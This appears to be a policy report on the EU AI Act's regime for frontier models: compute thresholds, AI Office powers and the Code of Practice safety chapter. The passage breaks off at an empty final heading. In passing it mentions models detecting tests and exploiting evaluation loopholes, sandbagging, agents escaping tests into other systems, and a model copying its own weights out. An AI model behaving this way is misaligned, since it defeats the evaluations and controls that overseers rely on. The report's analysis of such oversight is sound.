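# Can the European Union govern frontier AI and the computing power behind it?

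## What governing frontier AI would require of the EU

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer, and other companies build them into their own products. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known families. In 2024 the European Union (EU), a union of 27 states, adopted the AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes as the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere. However, nearly all the developers of the frontier models the EU is trying to govern are American or Chinese, and American companies also design most of the chips and run most of the large cloud services that these models depend on.

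### How a frontier model is made, and where a government can step in

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer starts with random values and feeds in text, code and images. For each passage, a computer predicts the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Doing this over trillions of fragments takes thousands of AI chips weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of fragments, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on ten trillion fragments of text would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

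The developer then refines the raw model with worked examples, human ratings and automatic rewards for solved problems, and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this later work and from letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. Larger initial training runs still help, but a rule that counts only the operations in the initial run captures a shrinking part of what makes a model capable.

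*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists four things a government could ask for at this stage: notice before a frontier training run, information about the company's physical security and cybersecurity, reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. Rules tied to dangerous abilities would be more direct, but the paper ties these duties to computing power because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release. As an incentive, it suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part. These measures suit a government with training runs on its territory or company headquarters in its jurisdiction, and the EU has few of either.

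Governing frontier AI also requires testing. Developers check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A regulator can demand the results or run its own tests, but either way the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

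Companies often use a model internally before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how these internal versions differ from the public ones. Some comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or launch new training runs. Because no customers or outside researchers can test these versions and report problems, a regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but the company must submit detailed reports on a model only when it places the model on the market. The Act also exempts models made and used solely for scientific research and development, and the amended law keeps this exemption (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In an AI company, research is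 hard to separate from ordinary business. Regulators in other dangerous industries address this lack of visibility by putting inspectors on site, as American regulators do in nuclear plants. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

The EU has the most control over a frontier model at release, because a company that wants European customers has to enter the European market. Its control after that depends on how the model is released. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and answers customers' requests from a data centre, so it can restrict or withdraw the model later if a regulator orders it to. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and an order to the provider can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

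The last point of intervention is the data centre where a closed model runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies like Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure could track when the computing power used to run a model passes a set level. This is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the cloud company would have to learn something about what its customer is doing. A related proposal, which *Beyond Training* (2026) traces to Egan and Heim, would have cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks must under money-laundering rules. This is easiest for a few large customers with long training jobs. It is harder for everyday use, which consists of a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software. Once capable open-weight models circulate, much use also bypasses the large clouds. *Beyond Training*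 concludes that supervision through such intermediaries is necessary but insufficient.

### Who does what in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law of 8 July 2026 that changed parts of the AI Act, followed this route. Its legal basis is the internal market article of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Article 114, which helps to explain why so much of European AI law begins to apply when a product reaches that market.

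The Commission is also the enforcer for frontier models. Article 88 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) gives it exclusive powers over providers of general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Commission set up the Office within its own department for communications networks, content and technology rather than as an independent agency, so the Office's officials work within an institution that also negotiates trade and promotes European industry. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the risks these officials police, which include chemical and biological attack, cyber offence and loss of control over AI.

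The AI Office is small for that job. It has more than 125 staff in six units, some of which promote AI in health care, robotics and industry, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

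National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications. They can also ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers. This national supervision has been slow to start. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

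Two advisory bodies matter for frontier models. On the AI Board sits one representative of each member state; it coordinates national authorities and advises on guidelines and implementing rules, and it had met ten times by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the European Commission reports. Neither body can order a company to do anything. (A separate Advisory Forum brings in companies and civil society groups.)

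A separate institution, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, handles computing power. The EU and participating countries have pooled money for supercomputers through it since 2018. By January 2026 it had bought twelve and was overseeing 19 "AI factories", centres that offer computing time and support to researchers and young companies. That month, an amended regulation added AI gigafactories to its tasks (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The Commission and the participating states each appoint one member to its board, which decides on funding and procurement (EuroHPC JU, *Governing Board*). EuroHPC allocates access to the machines it buys, but it has no authority over how private data centres use their own.

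### What the Union may decide and what stays national

The EU can act only where its member states have given it the power in a treaty. The European Commission sorts these powers into three kinds. In some fields, only the EU may legislate. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, these include the customs union, trade policy and competition rules for the internal market. In other fields, including the internal market and energy under the same treaty, member states may also legislate, but only to the extent that the EU has not. In the third group, the EU may only support what member states do.

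Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". If a model can break into computer networks, the Commission supervises it as a product, but the threat it poses to the state is a matter for 27 governments and their security services. The Commission has no intelligence service of its own to find out what a foreign developer is withholding.

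The EU shares power over energy with its member states, but under Article 194 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012), its measures may not affect a state's right to choose between energy sources or the general structure of its energy supply. Data centres for frontier AI need as much electricity as a city, so this leaves much of the decision about where to put them to national governments. States also keep any powers that the treaties do not confer on the Union, and most permits are national or local. European law sets some conditions, such as environmental assessments, but usually a municipality or regional authority approves construction and a national grid operator connects the site.

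### Five tests of effective governance

An authority can have legal power and still change nothing. Five tests separately assess the things it needs, because it may well pass one and fail another.

*Legal reach* means that the law covers both the company and the act. The EU has it if an American provider that sells a model in Europe must provide the same documents as a French one, but not if a company can avoid EU obligations by keeping its strongest model for its own engineers abroad. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU officials say their rules already give regulators the tools they need, while legal experts doubt how far the powers extend to AI agents that have broken out of tests into other companies' systems.

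*Knowledge* means that the regulator can see the model and understand what it sees. The AI Office would meet this requirement if it ran its own tests and found a danger the provider had missed. It would fail if it received a thousand pages of results and could not tell whether the provider had run the right tests. Martino Lena argues that access alone will not prevent that failure, because providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Kwon and Casper add that to use its powers on a model inside a company, a regulator needs information that it could get only by using those powers.

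*Compulsion* is the ability to change what a company does. The EU has this ability if a provider repairs or withdraws a model when the AI Office orders it to, but not if the provider pays a fine and carries on as before. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage sets the ceiling for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion a year could be fined up to €600 million. That is a large sum, but perhaps bearable for a company that spends many times as much on data centres.

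Rules also need *staying power*, the capacity to survive pressure from companies, from foreign governments and from Europeans who fear for their own industry. If another government threatens tariffs over a duty, the EU passes this test if the duty still takes effect on the date set in law, and fails if lawmakers respond to the threat by postponing the duty shortly before it would first apply.

*Control of computing power* differs from the other requirements because it concerns what Europe has rather than what it may forbid. The EU meets it if a European developer can train a frontier model in a data centre that no foreign government can cut off. The EU fails if a ministry loses the cloud service its models run on because of a decision in Washington. The Council of the EU expects the next generation of frontier models to need facilities with at least three to four times as many advanced AI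 processors as the most powerful AI factories.

### Two views of Europe's chances

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, holds that Europe can govern frontier AI and gains by doing so. She called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with the problems that AI agents pose, and argued that well-made regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Supporters of this position point first to the EU's market of about 450 million people, which a global company would not give up lightly. A company that has adapted its product for that market may find it cheapest to sell the same version everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The AI Act also applies directly in all 27 member states, as CMS's *EU AI Act* points out, so a provider cannot seek out the mildest national law, and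 it faces a single enforcer for its models. Supporters also see an advantage in acting early, because governments that write their rules later can borrow from the EU's text, and companies have already built their procedures around it.

Sceptics argue that the EU will hesitate to drive foreign frontier AI away, because its economy needs the technology and it has too little computing power and too few frontier developers to offer a substitute. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of experts writing in a personal capacity, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Sceptics also point to the pace of European procedure. Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, but the Commission could first enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026,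 several generations of models later. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. Most frontier AI companies also answer first to the United States, whose government opposes international regulation of AI and whose president, as Uuk notes, has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

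## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI by its intended use. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would face strict duties, while one selling a spam filter would face none. The draft had no chapter for models that can do both jobs and so have no single intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position, and in June 2023 Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected, and in November 2023 they jointly proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies argued that the law should regulate uses rather than models. In December, negotiators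 compromised on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the few most capable.

### Two tiers and how to count

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can integrate into their products. Developers can't measure that directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this criterion may still not count as general-purpose if its abilities are narrow. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and possibly another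 126, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products that contain them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place a model in the tier if it decides that the model's capabilities or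 impact are equivalent.

At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text from which it learns) takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.6 times the threshold. Meta released a model of about this size, the largest version of Llama 3.1, in July 2024. A provider can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's sample values for an Nvidia H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), the same training run would occupy 10,000 chips for about 84 days.

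The compute count is cumulative, covering the initial training run, later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose only use was to inform their engineers, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. The European Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25.

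A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications now come near a third. It chose a relative limit to treat large and small models equally, since the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. But removing the trained refusals from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so someone who does this and republishes the result would normally have no obligations under this chapter.

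### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Since developers reserve chips months ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the large training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The notice must give the compute figure, to two significant digits, and the method behind it. The provider doesn't need to wait for an answer, and the Act doesn't require a permit for training or release, whereas the EU does require one for medicines.

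The provider can argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards don't count as an argument, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still carries the risk they are meant to contain. The provider may succeed with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, such as poor actual or forecast benchmark scores. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

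Below the threshold, it is up to the Commission to designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Besides computation, these include the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission notes in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy and the tools it can use may also be decisive. The provider of a designated model must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

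The compute threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to act first. Above 10^25 FLOP, a provider must notify the Commission, which can fine it solely for failing to do so. Below the threshold, a provider can wait for the Commission to discover the model, gather evidence and write a decision. The provider's extra duties begin only when it receives that decision.

### What the threshold catches and misses

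Training computation has a practical advantage over any test of ability because a provider knows the figure before the model exists. A regulator can also roughly check the figure against the size of the data centre and the length of the training run. When the European Commission explained its lower limit of 10^23, it called training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one at present.

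The count stops at deployment, so it leaves out the computing power that a model uses while it answers. Two models with the same count can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, leaves a larger gap, because the Commission doesn't require providers to count the training of the large "parent" model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes one trillion tokens of private training text. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including these, adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, even though its parent's training used 3.6 times the threshold. If one company makes both models, however, it can't be sure that the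 Commission will treat the small one as separate. The Commission treats everything a provider does after a large training run as part of the same model's life, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that blur where one model ends and another begins.

Developers have also learned to get more from each operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the threshold, yet V3 competed with the best American models of its time on many benchmarks.

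Yet the threshold also catches too many models. When negotiators settled on 10^25 in late 2023, experts thought very few models exceeded it, one of them OpenAI's GPT-4. By May 2026 there were more than 30, according to an Epoch AI count reported second-hand in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026). That figure is uncertain because many developers keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. The official number should come from the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Each of their providers must notify the Commission, and each may argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The AI Office's small evaluation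 team would then spend its time on models that hardly anyone considers frontier AI.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without Parliament and the Council having to pass a new law. Experts and national governments have urged it to do so, but by April it had made no commitment, Bertuzzi reports. An internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has been looking for better measures. It assembled the pool of experts who advised the AI Office on classifying models, and the European Commission mentions a research project there on what should count as a general-purpose model. At the end of July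 2026, 10^25 was still the only number in Article 51.

Whether to raise the threshold depends on what the upper tier is for. If the aim is to monitor the leading developers, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this, since it refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't read it as a fixed level of ability. If the aim is to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do more than GPT-4 could in 2023, and the danger of a biological weapon doesn't depend on whether better models exist. The least bad solution is probably to raise the threshold for automatic notification and quickly designate smaller models when tests show dangerous abilities. That works only if the AI Office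 has the staff to find those models, and lowering the priority of the systemic-risk criteria works against this approach.

### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when authors and publishers have reserved their rights. They must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

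Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or for other companies. The Commission reads this exemption narrowly, so a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

For that upper tier, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack. Serious incidents, according to the European Commission, include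 the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Article 55 covers the right subjects, but it sets no level of risk above which a provider must stop, no list of required tests and no deadline in days for incident reports. Lawmakers left these details to a Code of Practice, which providers may follow to show compliance, and later to technical standards. A provider that follows neither must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. The vagueness is reasonable, because a test written into the Act in 2023 would be obsolete by now. But it also means that in a dispute over whether a provider tested enough, the Commission would have to prove what the state of the art was.

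### The powers in force since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, did not change that date. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this later deadline to such a model's whole lifecycle, which includes everything the provider later builds on the same initial training run. A provider could therefore argue that a much improved version from 2026 is legally an old model and does not have to comply until August 2027.

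The AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, before the rules became enforceable in August 2026, and "in one important way, nothing changes in August", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office intends to use its formal powers where these talks aren't enough. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) described a bigger change, announcing that the August date made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

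The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. It can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to assess compliance, as the European Commission's *Article 91* page explains. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is itself an offence. The Commission therefore does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before penalising its provider for failing to respond.

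If documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so if the information from the provider is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. This power helps most with the knowledge test, because the regulator no longer has to rely on the provider's choice of experiments. But the Commission can only request access, and the provider still has to grant it. These articles don't allow officials to enter a company's offices and copy its files, which the Commission can do in competition cases.

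According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring a request can lead to a fine. The drafting is uneven. The clause on compliance leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal, a far harsher measure, has only the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider facing withdrawal would surely argue in court that the Commission should have evaluated the model first. Providers can avoid a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

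Fines are the last resort. The 3 percent ceiling is based on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, it must also send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

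Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. Three percent of that is about $12.1 billion, so the alternative ceiling of €15 million would not matter. A fine that large would be among the largest regulatory fines in history, but Alphabet takes in that much in eleven days. Google might contest the use of its parent's revenue, because Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and has no rule on corporate groups. The ceiling is weakest against a young developer that has raised billions from investors but has hardly any sales, because it would risk a fine of at most €15 million.

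Having to withdraw a model from the EU market would hurt most providers more than a fine. A provider that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model, would lose more than 3 percent of its annual turnover after about eight weeks off the market. But European customers would lose the model too, so the Commission will find withdrawal the hardest of its powers to use.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing a problem. The AI Office has opened a complaints channel for the public, one for companies that build on a provider's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful, because outsiders can seldom see what a provider found in its own tests.

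### Reaching a company abroad

The Act applies to whoever places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly to include offering the model through a programming interface or cloud service, uploading it for download, and putting it inside a chatbot or phone app. It also includes purely internal use if the process is essential for a product or service that the company provides to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act may therefore cover a provider that never sells its best model but uses it to run a service for European customers. It is less clear how far this extends to models still being tested, because the Act's definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

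The law also covers models that reach Europe through another company. If an American developer supplies its model to another American company, and that company sells a product containing it in Europe, the developer counts as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. The company that sells the product then takes over the provider's duties, even though it did not train the model and may know little about it. The rule stops developers from avoiding their duties simply by supplying the model through another company, but the exclusion still lets them lawfully avoid those duties while others bring their technology to Europe.

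A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before entering the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and answers the AI Office's requests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Office can contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the Office why. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to appoint a representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

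The representative gives the Commission an address in Europe and a second set of documents within reach of European law. But it provides little independent insight, because the provider chooses the representative and can appoint its own European subsidiary. The representative also can't hand over information the provider never recorded. The fines in Article 101 apply to providers, so if a foreign company with no European assets refused to pay, the Commission's remaining leverage would be restricting the company's access to the European market.

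## The Code of Practice and what companies do under it

Article 55 of the AI Act sets only general safety duties, so providers and the AI Office need a more detailed text to judge compliance. European standards bodies take years to write technical standards, so the Act also provides for a code of practice, which experts can write faster and revise without a new law. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains nearly everything relevant to frontier AI, is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

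### Drafting and lobbying

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. According to the European Commission, they held three rounds of consultation and received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The chairs for the safety chapter were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

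The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included key performance indicators, which the AI Office could have used to measure each commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, dropped them. It had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final text has ten. Most of the missing commitments were merged into others, but some duties also became weaker. Protecting employees from retaliation, a separate commitment in the March draft, is one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture" in the final text. Outside evaluation also moved from its own commitment to an appendix, though it still binds signatories.

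Companies mostly lobbied for more time and lighter duties, and they had good access because the drafters held separate workshops for providers. The Code was due in May 2025 but came out three weeks before the duties began to apply in August. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that technology businesses were pressing the Commission to delay enforcement. Mistral and other European AI companies asked for two more years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, and 40 large businesses signed a petition called "Stop the Clock", which TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* also describes. The Commission refused to delay the model rules. The American government accused it of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories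 released*.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urged the Commission to keep the number that small by raising the threshold or finding a better one. They also called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, faster and better-paid recruitment of technical talent on the model of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and a team to follow developments at the frontier, a task then assigned to no one. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff and the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

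### Following a cyberattack through the safety chapter

Suppose a provider is training a model that is proving very good at finding flaws in software. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that give the provider something to do at every stage, beginning long before release.

The provider must first have a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it decides whether its models are safe enough. The framework lists trigger points during training, such as a certain amount of computation, at which the provider runs quick automated tests. It also includes the provider's estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has made so far. The provider must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release.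 It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

Each signatory must next identify the risks. It has to examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by people who previously lacked the skill. The signatory must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. It then writes scenarios in which, for example, a criminal group with two mediocre programmers uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, write the attack code and shut down 300 hospitals in one night.

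To analyse this risk, the provider studies past attacks, consults experts and tests the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities, which engineers call elicitation, as the criminals in the scenario would be. Giving the model one attempt and no tools would break this rule, because real criminals would let it try again and connect it to hacking software. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published tests with the rule and recorded good practices, including cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could generate. The provider must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly. Its testers need the version with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. The drafters consider 20 business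 days appropriate for most evaluations. The provider uses all this evidence to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, but it may express the estimate in words like "moderate".

The provider then compares the result with risk tiers it has defined itself. A lower cyber tier might cover models that can exploit known flaws, and a higher one might cover models that can break into well-defended systems without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider also adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

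This commitment is the most important in the chapter and leaves companies the most freedom. Two providers with equally dangerous models could both comply even if one releases its model and the other waits, provided each can justify its tiers to the AI Office. A common tier would be fairer and easier to enforce, but regulators would have to agree on how much cyber risk society should accept, which no government has managed to quantify for AI.

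Signatories then apply two kinds of safeguards. Safety mitigations limit what users can do with the model. The provider may train it to refuse attacks, monitor what users ask for, or at first give access only to vetted security companies that repair flaws. Security mitigations protect the weights, because a thief who copied them could remove the refusals. Signatories must defend against insiders, including the model itself, and against non-state attackers, whom Samwald and colleagues describe as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must defend against foreign intelligence services only if they expect such an attack. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable model can be downloaded. This is sensible because nobody needs to steal a model weaker than a free download, but it means that one company's release can end another's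 duty to protect its weights.

The provider must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report must contain the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, all relevant test results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more samples. It can also let a provider acting in good faith submit a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. The provider normally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months. The provider may redact only what national security laws require. An American provider could therefore lawfully omit its cyber test results if its government classified them, though these might be the results the AI Office most needs.

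The provider must also bring in independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed the full process or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators may not depend on the provider financially, and they must have the same quality of access as its own team. After release, the provider must give other researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

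If criminals do use the model against the hospitals, the provider must report it within two days if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when the provider learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring of users may delay the report. The provider must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The remaining commitments require the company to put a senior manager who isn't responsible for research or products in charge of monitoring risk, keep records for ten years, and publish summaries of its framework and reports where this helps to reduce risk.

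### Who signed, and what a signature changes

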